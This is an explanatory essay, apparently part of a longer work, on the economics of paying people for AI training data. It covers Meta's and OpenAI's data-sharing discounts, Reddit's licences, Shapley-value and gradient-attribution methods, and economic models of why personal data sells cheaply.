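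The contributor tier gives better evidence about *c*, the customer's cost of giving data, than about *D*. Setting aside the speed limits, a programmer who takes the discount values keeping that month's data out of training at less than $19.60, and one who pays the standard price values it at more. The share of customers on each tier would therefore be very informative, but Meta hasn't made it public. Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026) reports that the company didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about the tier.

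Even that share would apply to programmers and businesses, who use far more tokens than ordinary people do. Suppose Ana wrote her letter to the landlord through the API, using 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. The contributor tier would save her about one cent, or less than 30 cents a month if she wrote such a letter every day.

### OpenAI's free tokens

OpenAI has offered an equally explicit trade through its API since at least March 2025, contrary to Tunguz's statement that no other developer did. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets out the terms. OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, but an organisation that OpenAI considers eligible gets a daily allowance of free tokens if its owner turns sharing on.

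| Organisation's usage tier | Larger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 250,000 tokens a day | 2.5 million tokens a day |
| 3–5 | 1 million tokens a day | 10 million tokens a day |

The allowance resets at midnight UTC. If a request would take the day's total over the limit, OpenAI bills the whole request at the normal rate. The owner can stop sharing at any time, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the programme.

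The programmer in the Meta example uses about 400,000 tokens a day. An eligible organisation in the upper tiers could do that much work on the larger models for free. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger-model allowance could save an organisation at most $30 a day, or $900 in a 30-day month. That assumes it used all one million tokens on output, for which Siegler quotes a price of $30 per million. Real savings would be lower, because most tokens are input, which is cheaper.

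Unlike Meta's discount, OpenAI's payment has a cap. An organisation that sends 3 million tokens a day to the larger models shares all of them with OpenAI but gets at most 1 million free, so it gets nothing in return for the other 2 million and pays the usual price to use them. Organisations that don't qualify for free tokens can also share their data, but they get nothing extra except some free test runs if they share their evaluation data too.

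Ana is in that position when she uses ChatGPT, except that for her, sharing is on from the start. OpenAI asks businesses to opt in and gives some of them free tokens, while it asks consumers to opt out and gives them nothing extra for staying in. (Whether a choice with a discount attached is better consent is a separate matter.)

The free tokens may also go to someone other than the people whose words OpenAI trains on. If a furniture shop runs its customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API and turns on data sharing, the shop gets the tokens, but its customers supply much of the text. OpenAI requires the shop to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it to leave out sensitive or confidential information, but doesn't require it to pass on any of the benefit to its customers.

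### Reddit's licences

Developers also pay platforms large sums for data. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, Quartz reports. In its 2024 stock-market prospectus, Reddit put the total value of its data licences at $203 million, over terms of two to three years.

Reddit reported an average of about 73 million daily visitors and 268 million weekly visitors for the last quarter of 2023. Google's payment comes to 82 cents a year for each daily visitor, or 22 cents for each weekly visitor. All the licences together come to $2.78 per daily visitor over their full terms of two to three years.

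These averages give only a rough idea of what one person's posts sell for. Some users have written thousands of detailed answers, while many visitors read without posting, and people who left years ago wrote much of the archive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Google's licence as continuing access for both search and training, so only part of the 82 cents pays for training data.

Reddit received the money and shared none of it with its users, although they may benefit indirectly if the income helps keep the forum running. Before the deals, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that the company shouldn't give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free, and users could argue the same about giving their posts to Reddit.

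A licence is better evidence of *D* than Meta's discount, because the buyer pays real money and wouldn't knowingly pay more than the data is worth to it. Google must have expected at least $60 million a year of benefit, counting any legal risk it avoided by having permission. The price doesn't show how much more than that the data was worth to Google, and it leaves out what other buyers gain. Reddit can sell them the same posts because the licence isn't exclusive. Huffman evidently thought the first deals were too cheap. In July 2025 he said that "every variable has changed" since Reddit signed them, and the company has discussed contracts under which it would earn more as its posts become more valuable to AI-written answers.

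### Who gets paid in other data deals

Most data deals, like Reddit's, don't pay the people who created the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 7 did. In the other 17, the money went only to intermediaries such as publishers and platforms.

Both authors have a stake in the subject. They work at Open Data Labs, and Kazlauskas is also chief executive of Vana, a company that helps individuals pool and sell their data. A finding that creators go unpaid is good for Vana's business. The paper's information about the deals comes from company filings, announcements and press reports, which anyone can check. But most data deals stay private, and the public ones may not be typical.

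The paper's list of deals is less clear-cut than the split into 7 and 17 suggests. It marks the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which has a royalty fund for contributors, as paying creators in part. It marks several other deals, including the academic publisher Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft, as unclear on whether creators got anything. It also includes Salesforce's purchase of the data-management company Informatica, where there were no obvious creators to pay. It would be safer to say that a minority of these deals clearly paid creators than that 17 of them clearly didn't.

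Where creators do get paid, there is usually a recognisable work with a price of its own. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give several such prices.

| What the developer licenses | Reported price | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| A non-fiction book from HarperCollins | $5,000 | Publisher and author, half each |
| A minute of unpublished video | $1 to $4 | The video's creator |
| An independent music track | €0.30 to €2 | Artists share in the payment |
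| A stock image from Freepik | 2 to 4 cents | Freepik |

The paid creators in the list are authors, journalists, musicians, video makers and hired experts. None of the deals paid ordinary people for forum posts or conversations with a chatbot. One reason Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mention is that a single person has too little data to be worth a contract with a large developer.

### Selling one's own data

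Some companies try to get around the problem of size by selling data on behalf of many individuals. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* describes one such marketplace, which Verb opened in August 2026. A user installs a tracker on her phone that records activity such as shopping and social media use. She can switch off any category, such as searches, and Verb says it excludes passwords, text messages and health data. She sets her own price, using Verb's estimate as a guide, and can refuse to sell to particular companies. Cyrus Beschloss, the chief executive, expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers.

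Verb announced no payouts at its launch. A seller's asking price is weak evidence of the data's value until somebody pays it. Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data struggled to catch on.

More than a million people have contributed data to Vana's pools, and pool members decide together which companies may train on the data. Typical payouts are a few dollars per person, according to Quartz. Kazlauskas says that her own data "isn't that valuable" but that pooled data from tens of thousands or millions of people is valuable.

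Even if Vana paid a few dollars every month, that would be far below the $80 a month that the median American in Winegar and Sunstein's survey wanted for access to personal data. The people who join such a marketplace are presumably those who mind sharing least, so the payouts can't prove that $80 is an exaggeration for everyone else, but they do show that a person who really wants that much is unlikely to find a buyer at present. If she uses a free service that trains on her data by default, the developer gets the data without having to ask what she would accept for it.

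## How much one person's data contributes to a model

A person's marginal contribution to a model is how much worse the model would be, or how much less it would earn, without her data. If Ana had never written her dishwasher post, GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly be just as good, since many other people have explained how to fix a leaking dishwasher. The same is true of nearly everyone else whose posts or chats OpenAI trained on. Each user's marginal contribution can therefore be close to zero, even though OpenAI would have had nothing to train on without any of their data.

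This makes it hard to split *D*, the data's worth to the developer, into individual amounts. People who agree on all the facts can still get very different answers if they use different rules to split it.

### Three ways to divide the same earnings

Suppose Ana and two other users supply data of the same kind and quality, and each additional user's data increases what a developer earns from its model.

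| Users whose data the developer has | Model's earnings | Added by the latest user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 |

One rule pays each user her marginal contribution. If a model earns 100 with data from three users and would earn 90 without Ana's, she gets 10. The other two also get 10 each, and the developer keeps 70. The rule values each user's data as if it were added last, although only one user's can be. No user gets credit for the first 90, which wouldn't exist without users either. Calling the rule fair assumes that Ana deserves only what her data adds once everyone else has contributed, and that the developer may keep the rest. Ordinary markets work roughly this way, since a farmer gets the going price for a sack of wheat even though people would starve without farmers.

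The Shapley value averages what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could arrive, instead of treating everyone as the last to arrive. Three users can arrive in six orders. Ana comes first in two of them, adding 60, second in two, adding 30, and last in two, adding 10. Her average is (60 + 30 + 10) / 3, or 33.3. The other two users have the same average, so the three of them share the whole 100. That split is fair only if the developer is owed nothing for its computers and engineers, or if somebody has already paid for them.

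The developer can also count as a fourth participant. Without the developer there is no model, so the users' data earns nothing until the developer joins. The developer is equally likely to join first, second, third or fourth, and adds 0, 60, 90 or 100 respectively, an average of 62.5. The three users split the remaining 37.5 equally, so each gets 12.5. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating the developer the same way when working out how much of its revenue it should share with copyright owners.

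This calculation makes the moral assumption that being irreplaceable counts as contributing. The developer gets five times as much as Ana because nobody can replace it, while the users can replace each other. A critic might call that bargaining power and deny that it justifies a larger share. If a second developer could train the model equally well, the same calculation would give the developers 23 each and the users 18 each, though nobody's data or work had changed. If instead there were one developer and the three users acted as a single participant, the users would get 50 together, or 16.7 each.

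The four-way split is also unstable, because the developer and two of the users get 87.5 between them but could earn 90 by dropping the third user. Such a split lies outside what game theorists call the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by itself. The Shapley value doesn't always lie in the core, as *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) notes. In this example, no division in the core gives any user more than her marginal contribution of 10. Paying each user 12.5 would therefore take something beyond voluntary individual deals, such as a law or a users' union.

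### The general formula and its cost

For a set *N* of *n* participants, let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* would earn by itself. The Shapley value of participant *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

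In the four-way split, Ana adds 60 when she joins the developer alone, with a weight of 1/12. She adds 30 to each of the two groups made up of the developer and one other user, and each has a weight of 1/12. She adds 10 when she joins the developer and both other users, with a weight of 1/4. Groups without the developer earn nothing with or without her, so her share is 5 + 5 + 2.5, or 12.5, as before.

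Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has four properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two participants who would add the same to every group get the same.
- A participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the participants make two separate products, their shares of each simply add up.

These conditions leave out much of what people care about in fair pay, though they seem hard to object to. Under them, a user who spent a week writing careful answers gets no more than one who pasted in equally useful text in a minute, and users get nothing extra for revealing painful private facts.

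An exact calculation needs *v*(*S*) for every possible group, which means training a model on each group's data and measuring how well it performs. With *n* participants there are 2^*n* possible groups, so thirty people can form more than a billion. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes the calculation as NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no exact method that stays fast as the number of participants grows.

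Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, were among the first to apply the Shapley value to machine learning, and they called the result Data Shapley. They asked how to compensate each of 1,000 patients whose records had trained a model to predict heart disease. To make the calculation feasible, they sampled random orders of the patients, added one patient's data at a time, and stopped when adding more made almost no difference. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed other approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*.

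Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on medical records from the UK Biobank. When they removed the patients with the highest values, predictions of cancer quickly got worse, and when they removed those with the lowest, predictions improved. They also valued the data from 22 health centres for predicting colon cancer. Nottingham's value was clearly negative, probably because age, the best predictor elsewhere, didn't separate sick from healthy patients in its sample. Such values are useful for choosing training data but an awkward basis for pay, since Nottingham's patients had done nothing wrong and gave the same kind of information as everyone else.

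Sampling still requires many training runs. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes using 64 random orders and a small stand-in for the real model. That means at most 640 training runs for ten data sources, but it could mean 64 million for a million users. Wang and colleagues tested their royalty scheme on a language model with five "owners", including Wikipedia and the software site GitHub. They expect it to work best with "a handful of owners", because a very small source would get a tiny share that depends partly on chance. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and that difference could easily be larger than the effect of Ana's post.

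### What happens with millions of users

Even if each person's contribution could be measured exactly, it would shrink as more people contributed data. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, estimated how much single examples, such as film reviews, improved small models trained on datasets of different sizes. On average, an example's marginal contribution was close to *c* / *k*^*α*, where *k* is the size of the dataset and *c* and *α* depend on the example. The exponent *α* was often between 1 and 1.5.

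If *α* is 1.25, each example's marginal contribution falls by a factor of 316 when a developer goes from one million examples to 100 million. A developer that paid for examples by their marginal contribution would have 100 times as many to pay for, but its total bill would fall to about a third of what it was. These models are very different from a chatbot, though, and the researchers measured prediction error, which may not track revenue.

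The Shapley value falls too, though a little more slowly. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that, under certain conditions, one source's value shrinks in proportion to (log *I*) / *I* as the number of sources *I* grows. Going from a thousand sources to a million cuts that value by a factor of about 500. They assume that a model's quality depends smoothly on the mix of data. A source's value then depends on its size and on how much it usefully differs from everyone else's data. On this account, Ana's dishwasher post is worth very little because it is typical, while chats in a language that few users write might be worth far more.

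*Fair Allocation in Crowd-Sourced Systems* (Assif P K, Kennedy and Saniee, 2023) reaches a conclusion that sounds much better for users. In a system with an essential founder and a large crowd of identical participants, it finds that the crowd should get between half and two-thirds of the total value. The split depends on how that total grows. If it rises in proportion to the *m*th power of the number of participants, the founder's Shapley share approaches 1 / (*m* + 1). The founder therefore gets half when *m* is 1 and a third when *m* is 2, the exponent often assumed for communication networks. But the analysis leaves out saturation, where the first users add more than later ones, as one would expect with training data.

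Suppose, using invented figures, that chats from 100 million users earn a developer $1 billion a year, and that doubling the number of users would raise this by only 7% (*m* = 0.1). The Shapley value gives each user $10 a year if it is calculated among users alone, but 91 cents if the developer is treated as essential, since the developer then takes 91% of the total. Payment by marginal contribution gives each user about $1. We could not determine which of these amounts is fair by measuring the data.

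### Tracing influence through gradients

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples influenced a model or one of its outputs. For large models, researchers now mostly use it instead of retraining the model to see what each example contributes. The usual methods rely on gradients, which training software already computes to decide how to adjust the model's parameters. A gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on a given piece of text.

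Suppose a chatbot has told someone how to fix a dishwasher. An attribution method computes one gradient for that answer and another for Ana's post. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on her post pushed the model towards giving that answer, and the post gets a high score. More refined methods, called influence functions, also correct for how sensitive the model's error is to changes in different parameters. They estimate how the answer would have changed if the developer had removed the post and retrained the model. The score therefore estimates the post's marginal contribution, and paying people by it assumes that they deserve to be paid according to their marginal contribution.

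*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate Shapley values while the model trains. Each training step changes the model so little that the combined effect of its examples is close to the sum of their separate effects, which makes each example's share easy to calculate. The method then adds up these shares over all the steps. In a trial with GPT-2, a small early language model, it gave negative values to about 16% of a well-known training collection. The researchers also found that a text helped the model predict a complete rewrite of it, so an author might deserve credit even when the model copies none of her words.

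However, the credit a text gets this way depends on when it comes up in training. General text contributes most at the start, when the model is learning basic grammar, and specialised text matters more later. The main attraction of the Shapley value was that it averages over every possible order, and this method partly loses that advantage. The developer must also choose the test questions before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. This is difficult for a chatbot, because people will use it in unforeseen ways.

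Gradient methods have become much faster. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients to process data up to 6,500 times as fast as an earlier method. They warned that computing gradients for all of a large model's pretraining data could still cost over $1 million. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. Each run covered 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about one forty-millionth of ten trillion tokens. These were speed tests, and a developer with more processors could cover far more.

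Accuracy is a bigger problem, especially when many people supply the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. They checked how many of those documents the attribution methods ranked at the top. TRAK, another method that compresses gradients, found about 90% of them when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, a slower method, fell from 70% to 45%.

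Gradient methods fail partly because a model's gradient is very small for words it already predicts with confidence, even if those words carry the fact in question. Yu and colleagues corrected for this and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The failure therefore isn't inherent in gradient methods, although how well the fix works on a commercial chatbot's messy data is still unknown. Even finding all 50 documents doesn't settle how much to pay for each, because the model would know the fact just as well without any one of them.

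### A developer can lower the payments

Attribution-based pay gives developers a reason to want low attribution scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could reduce what it owed without breaking any rules. They trained a very small model (11 million parameters) on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg. In each test, the developer could use 5 of the books for free and had to pay the other 15 books' authors whenever attribution credited their work. An independent party did the attribution, using the real books and model.

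The researchers then trained the model further in ordinary ways. The authors' pay fell by as much as 62.5% when calculated with TRAK and 16.7% with LoGra.

| | Accuracy on the authors' books | Authors' share of each dollar (TRAK) | Authors' share of each dollar (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.1% | 72 cents | 72 cents |
| After more training on the authors' books alone | 60.5% | 65 cents | 67 cents |
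| After the training that cut pay most | 48.4% | 26 cents | 60 cents |

Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages it hadn't seen. It fell from 68.1% to 48.4%, a severe drop that few developers would accept in a product just to save on royalties. But the model kept the authors' style, even though the developer in this experiment paid them much less for it. A language model that had to guess which of the 20 books each output resembled was right 67% of the time before the training and 82% after it.

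The smaller effect may be more worrying because it came from a common practice. Developers often train a model further on material they want it to learn well, and doing so here cut the authors' pay by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. An auditor would find it hard to prove that the developer did this to save money, and it might not have. Keating and colleagues acknowledge that they used a tiny model and only two attribution methods, and they don't argue that every payment scheme of this kind must fail. But anyone who proposes one has to explain how it would withstand a developer that follows the rules and prefers to pay less. An equal payment for each book would have given the authors 75 cents of every dollar however the developer trained its model.

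### Could developers pay chatbot users this way?

A large company could afford the calculation, so cost probably isn't what rules it out. If computing gradients for all the data cost $1 million and the developer had 100 million users, that would be one cent per user. Repeating the calculation for each new model, and scoring enough of its answers to see whose data mattered, would add to this.

Attribution scores would be least reliable for the chatbot users whose pay they were supposed to determine. Thousands of users ask a chatbot to write to their landlord and then make similar corrections, and attribution methods handle that kind of repetition badly. They are more likely to credit a novelist whose book is unlike any other. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls data attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and suggests that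 the affected parties negotiate what it should measure in each case. That is possible for a publisher but not for 100 million chatbot users negotiating individually.

Users could also increase their payments by submitting duplicate data. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can copy data at almost no cost. Suppose that in the three-user example, with the users sharing the full 100, Ana opens a second account and pastes in the same material. Under the Shapley value, she now counts as two people, and her accounts together get 41.7, up from 33.3. The other users drop to 29.2 each, although the model is no better. Paying by marginal contribution would prevent this, because removing either of Ana's accounts would not make the model worse, so both would get zero. But two strangers who happened to supply the same information would also get zero.

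Paying users for their influence on a model would also reduce their privacy, because the developer would have to keep a record of which conversations came from each user for as long as the model earned money. Some users would rather have the developer delete that record than receive a dollar a year.

Attribution is more promising for large groups of data than for one person's data. A developer can train a smaller model without any user chats, or without any thumbs-up ratings, and see how much worse it gets. When a whole group is removed, similar data from other users can't make up for the loss, and the effect is large enough to distinguish from chance. The developer could then divide a sum among the group by a simple rule, such as equal payments, without measuring each person's contribution. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution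 by how much it helps developers make decisions about pretraining. Those decisions don't require knowing what any one user contributed.

Even a group's contribution is measured as a change in error or accuracy, which someone must then convert into money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list estimating data's contribution to production as an open problem in their field. A developer could estimate the conversion from its own sales, for instance by checking how many more people subscribe when the model improves by a given amount. Outsiders don't have those figures, so users would have to trust the company that owed them money to calculate the amount.

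## Why the market price of personal data is low

One user's data adds so little to a large model that a developer has little reason to pay much for it. But the price also depends on what sellers will accept, and people in surveys ask for far more than companies pay. Economists have several explanations for why companies still get data so cheaply, and under some of them users can lose a lot even though the price is low.

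### When other people have already shared

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that acquires data to predict things about its users, such as what they would buy. The platform can pay in money or in free services, so the model covers users who exchange their data for a free service. Users lose privacy as the predictions improve. Because people resemble each other, one person's data also improves predictions about others, an effect called a data externality. If other people's data already reveals most of what the platform wants to know about a user, she has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data at a low price.

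Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through a version with two users. Suppose a platform wants to know how much Ana and her neighbour Ben would each pay for a dishwasher. Its uncertainty about each of them is the average squared error of its best guess, scaled to equal 1 before the platform has any data. The correlation between the amounts they would pay is *ρ*, which is 0 if the amounts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Each person's data shows the true amount plus a random error with a variance of 1. Full privacy is worth *v* = $12 to each user, and a user loses privacy in proportion to the fall in the platform's uncertainty about them.

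If Ana alone shares her data, the platform's uncertainty about her falls from 1 to 1/2. She loses half her privacy, so the platform must pay her $6.

If Ben shares and Ana doesn't, his data lowers the uncertainty about her to

*w* = 1 − *ρ*²/2.

Data with an error variance of 1 always reduces an uncertainty of *w* to *w*/(1 + *w*). If Ana shares too, the uncertainty about her therefore falls to (2 − *ρ*²)/(4 − *ρ*²). Her own decision costs her only the difference between the two, so the platform must pay her

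*v*[*w* − *w*/(1 + *w*)] = *v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / [2(4 − *ρ*²)].

Ben is in the same position, which makes the total payment *v*(2 − *ρ*²)²/(4 − *ρ*²).

| Correlation | Privacy each user loses | Payment to each user | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| 0.5 | $6.40 | $4.90 | $9.80 |
| 0.9 | $7.52 | $2.66 | $5.33 |
| 1 | $8.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

With perfect correlation, Ana loses $8 worth of privacy and gets $2. Refusing wouldn't help her, because she would still lose $6 worth of privacy through Ben's data and would get nothing. Above a correlation of about 0.85, the platform pays less for both users' data than the $6 it would pay for one user's. The total keeps falling as more people join. If 99 users all had the same true figure, the platform could get everyone's data for 12 cents in total, though each would lose $11.88 worth of privacy.

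Such a trade does harm overall if the platform gains less than the users lose. Suppose complete knowledge of each user is worth $6 to the platform. With perfect correlation, it learns two-thirds of what there is to know about Ana and Ben, which is worth $8, and pays them $4 in total. Together they lose $16 worth of privacy, so they end up $12 worse off and the platform $4 better off. If complete knowledge were worth more than $12 per user to the platform, the trade would create value overall, but the payments to Ana and Ben would be just as low.

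In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, users who care little about privacy always sell their data, and anyone who resembles them loses privacy whether or not she sells too. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) describes how the harm also reaches people who never deal with the company that holds the data, because other firms use the data to set the prices these people pay.

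If this account is right, a low price doesn't show that people care little about privacy. A programmer who accepts Meta's discount shows only that sharing costs her less than the discount, given what everyone else shares. She might pay far more than that for a world in which nobody shared. Similarly, the students wanted $55 to quit TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid to shut it down for everyone.

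The $2 price depends on Ana and Ben each expecting the other to share. If each expected the other to refuse, both would hold out for $6. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) describes how a company can avoid this by approaching people one at a time and paying each enough to accept, given that the earlier ones have. With identical users, the payments in our example would be $6, $2, $1, 60 cents and so on, and would total less than $12 however many people joined. To get a better price, users would have to agree to refuse together, which is one argument for collective bargaining.

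### When other people's data helps

Data externalities can also be good for users. Bergemann and colleagues model consumers who aren't sure how much they want a product. A company buys their data, sells it to the product's maker and shares it with them. Other people's data helps each consumer judge whether the product suits her, but also helps the maker set a price closer to the most she would pay.

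Let *G* be the share of the variation in consumers' true valuations that a set of data explains. The effect on Ana of everyone else's sharing is

½(*G*ₐₗₗ − *G*ₒwₙ) − ⅜*G*ₒₜₕₑᵣₛ,

where the subscripts stand for everyone's data, Ana's own data and everyone else's. The first term is her benefit from learning about the product, and the second is her loss from the maker's better-informed pricing. Suppose a great many consumers have the same taste, so that *G* is close to 1 both for everyone's data and for everyone else's. Then other people's sharing helps Ana if her own data explains less than a quarter of the variation, as it might for an unfamiliar gadget. If she already knows her own mind, as she probably does about bread, their sharing hurts her.

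The company has to pay Ana ⅜(*G*ₐₗₗ − *G*ₒₜₕₑᵣₛ) for her data, which is close to zero for both the gadget and the bread. So we can't tell from a low price whether users gain or lose from each other's sharing.

The price stays higher when other people's data can't replace Ana's. Suppose patients have unrelated needs for a treatment but all misjudge its risks in the same way. On its own, their data doesn't reveal Ana's needs, but it can reveal the shared mistake and help her correct her own judgement. The company would have to pay her ⅜*G*ₐₗₗ, but the maker would pay at most ¼*G*ₐₗₗ per consumer. The company would lose money, so it wouldn't collect the data even if sharing would benefit the patients. Acemoglu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the errors in different people's data are unrelated, which makes each person's data a partial substitute for everyone else's.

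Removing names also lowers the price. Bergemann and colleagues show that if a company collects data without identities, the payment per person falls toward zero as the number of consumers grows, provided the errors in different people's data are unrelated. The company's total payment stays below a fixed limit, while its revenue grows in proportion to the number of consumers. If the company keeps the names, the payment per person doesn't fall to zero, because only a person's own data can reveal how they differ from everyone else.

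### Dominant buyers

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2017), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, put more of the blame on the buyers. They argue that a few dominant companies have benefited from treating data as free, and call these companies data monopsonists. A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, who can hold down prices.

Suppose 100 people would share their data for $1 each and another 50 only for $2. Each person's data is worth $3 to the only buyer, which must offer everyone the same price. At $1 it pays $100 for data worth $300, a profit of $200. At $2 it pays $300 for data worth $450, a profit of $150. It therefore offers $1 and does without the other 50 people's data. For an ordinary good, competing buyers would bid the price up towards $3.

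Monopsony and data externalities both lead to low prices, but a monopsonist of this kind buys too little data, while the platform in *Too Much Data* tends to buy too much. Training on everyone's chats by default looks more like the second case. However, Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also argue that treating data as free gives users less reason to contribute. A developer could easily have too many routine chats and too few carefully written corrections.

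The two explanations can also work together. The platform in *Too Much Data* has the bargaining power to make each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it never pays more than the least she would accept. Other people's sharing lowers that minimum. Chatbot users can choose among several developers, so "one dominant buyer" describes their market poorly. But once a user has written to ChatGPT, OpenAI has her conversation and doesn't have to outbid Google for it.

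### Why competition may not raise the price

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) describes data as nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same data at once without using it up. Companies therefore don't have to outbid each other for data, as they would for an ordinary good that only one buyer can have.

*Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi, 2019) argues that companies can be discouraged from competing for personal data because people can share the same data with more than one company. Suppose one company collects people's locations and resells them. If a second company offered to pay for the same data, people would share it with both, and the two companies would then undercut each other when reselling it. The second company can foresee this and doesn't make an offer, so the first can go on paying very little.

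Ichihashi's argument best fits companies that resell data. OpenAI and Google mainly use chats to train their own models, and both could gain from the same chats. Each would still gain less if the other had them too, because their models would become more alike and they would have to compete harder on price.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between two platforms can raise the price of data somewhat. Some users split up between the platforms so that other people's data reveal less about them. But they then lose the benefits of all using the same service, and overall welfare can be lower than with one platform. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a user who gets services from several platforms, which sell her data to an outside buyer. Adding platforms increases total welfare and benefits the buyer, but doesn't necessarily make the user better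 off, even counting the extra services.

### Who should own the data?

Because data can be reused, Jones and Tonetti are more concerned about companies keeping it to themselves. A carmaker that owns its customers' driving data may refuse to sell it to rivals, for fear that those rivals will drive the carmaker out of business. Every company then trains its self-driving software on less data than it could have used. The carmaker also uses more of its customers' data than they would like, because it doesn't bear the loss of privacy.

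If the customers owned the data, they could weigh their privacy against the payment and sell to several carmakers. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti report that, in their model, consumer ownership produces better results than company ownership under a very wide range of assumptions and often comes close to the best possible outcome. They expect cars would cost more, because the maker would no longer get exclusive data with each sale, but that customers could make up the difference by selling their data. Similarly, a chatbot company might charge users more if it had to buy their conversations.

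Jones and Tonetti's conclusion holds only if it matters who owns the data at first. According to the Coase theorem, initial ownership doesn't affect how something ends up being used, as long as people can bargain freely and make binding deals. Jones and Tonetti assume such deals fail because consumers can't commit to selling to only one company, and companies can't commit to not using or selling the data they hold. The assumption about companies is believable because companies have often broken public promises about data. The model leaves out price discrimination, one of the main harms in the models of data externalities.

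Ownership alone wouldn't fix low prices, because an owner considers her own privacy but not her neighbour's. In the two-user example, Ana and Ben already own their data, and each still sells it for as little as $2.

### The cost of paying people

Administrative problems may partly explain the low price. If a user's data is worth $1 a year to a developer, and it costs $2 to check her identity, keep records and send the money, the developer would lose money by paying her. There is also no standard way to set the price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found five different pricing methods in data deals, ranging from licences charged by the unit to commissioned work.

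The cost of paying users individually explains the lack of cheques better than the lack of discounts. Meta and OpenAI already reward data sharing through customers' existing accounts, which costs little per customer. A developer could give subscribers to a service like ChatGPT a dollar off in the same way.

Paying for chats might also attract worthless ones. People now use chatbots mostly because they want help, so their chats reveal real problems and how users react to the answers. If a developer paid 10 cents a chat, some people would write software to generate thousands of useless chats. The developer would then have to spend money on filtering, which would make honest users' chats worth less to it. Meta's discount largely avoids this problem because customers still pay for every token, so nobody profits from sending nonsense. OpenAI limits the problem by putting a daily cap on its free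 tokens.

But not paying people for their data can also lower its quality. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examines 73 data deals, only six of which mention sharing revenue with contributors. It argues that people with no continuing stake in their data have no financial reason to maintain its quality or watch for misuse. The risk of junk is a good reason not to pay for every chat. But developers already pay annotators for work they have checked, so that risk is a weak reason not to pay for useful chats.

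### Do these models apply to AI training?

In models of data externalities, the company wants to learn about its users. A developer training a chatbot usually wants data that shows how to write a good letter or fix a dishwasher, and may not care who the user is. Whether the models still apply depends on what users lose by sharing their data.

Ana may worry that a chatbot could repeat something she wrote about her health. Other people's chats don't reveal that information, so this is like the case of zero correlation, in which the platform must pay for her whole loss. Data externalities therefore can't explain why developers get such chats for free. Default settings, or users' ignorance of them, are more likely explanations.

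A professional who fears competition from the model is much more like Ana in the two-user example. Suppose a model trained on the work of a million translators costs each of them $5,000 a year. If one translator withheld her work, the model would be almost as good and she would still lose $4,999.99. She would therefore share her work for anything over a cent. The developer could buy everyone's work for about $10,000, while the translators would lose $5 billion in total.

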